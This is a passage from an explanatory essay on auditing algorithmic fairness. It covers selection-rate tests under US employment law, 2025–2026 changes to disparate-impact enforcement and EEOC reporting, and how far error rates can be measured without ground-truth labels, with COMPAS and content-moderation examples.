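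Labels become relevant when the employer defends the practice. It can argue that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business, often with a validation study that compares test scores with ratings of job performance. Those ratings can be biased, like the supervisors' rankings in the *Albemarle* case. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* also accept tests that sample the work itself, such as a typing test for a typist, and these need no performance ratings.

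This is a better use of selection rates than the Fairness Compass makes. An employer with a low ratio has to explain it, but nobody has to assume that the groups are equally qualified. Forcing the rates to be equal can break the law. Yeom and Tschantz cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had discarded the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, so an American employer generally can't set a separate threshold for each group. However, a selection-rate test gives nobody a reason to investigate a tool that hires equal shares of men and women but picks less qualified women over more qualified ones.

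### The American rules in late 2026

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion against the Uniform Guidelines. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the department concluded that the Guidelines' approach to disparate impact and validation conflicts with Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The government's personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations as of 31 July, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

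The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, plans to rescind the Guidelines altogether. Ogletree, another law firm, notes that the EEOC's agenda is a statement of intent and does not change the law. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was projected for November 2026, would take effect in January 2027, and would not bind other agencies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Even on the projected timetable, the Guidelines would stay in force until the end of 2026.

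The order and the opinion do not repeal disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue. Law firms still advise employers to monitor their selection rates, as DLA Piper does in its *US federal* bulletin. Rescinding the Guidelines would probably affect validation more than monitoring. Any employer can divide one selection rate by another without official guidance, but the Guidelines also include instructions for validation studies, among them the warning that measures of job performance may be biased.

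Selection-rate tests don't need labels, but they do need records of group membership, and the federal government may soon collect fewer of these. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report the make-up of their workforce. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) says the requirement is 60 years old and covers tens of thousands of private employers. The reports count employees, not applicants, so a company could still calculate its own selection rates without them, but regulators would find it harder to identify companies to examine more closely.

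### What an auditor can measure without a ground truth

Discussing COMPAS, Buyl and De Bie write that without a ground truth "one cannot even measure algorithmic fairness in this setting". Their claim is about false positive rates, and it is partly right. Arrest records alone cannot give the share of harmless defendants whom COMPAS flagged, because the records do not identify all the harmless defendants.

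An auditor can measure the gap in the share flagged without labels, but that gap doesn't show whether the flags were deserved. The bounds on error rates show that the false positive rate was higher for Black defendants, provided that the police arrested no innocent people and missed reoffenders amounting to at most 10% of each group. The conclusion no longer follows if that limit is raised to 12%, which is not an extreme assumption, so Buyl and De Bie have good reason to urge caution about any measure that needs a ground truth.

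Their claim is too strong for a hospital that can give a definitive test to a random sample of patients, because the hospital can use the results to estimate the error rates with a known margin of uncertainty. The claim is most convincing when the labels are contested. An auditor can report the false positive rate for dialect posts under the outsiders' labels and under the community's, or use differential parity to show that the outsiders judge those posts more harshly than the community does. Making either measurement more precise would not establish how many harmless posts the classifier flags, because the two sides disagree about which posts are harmless.
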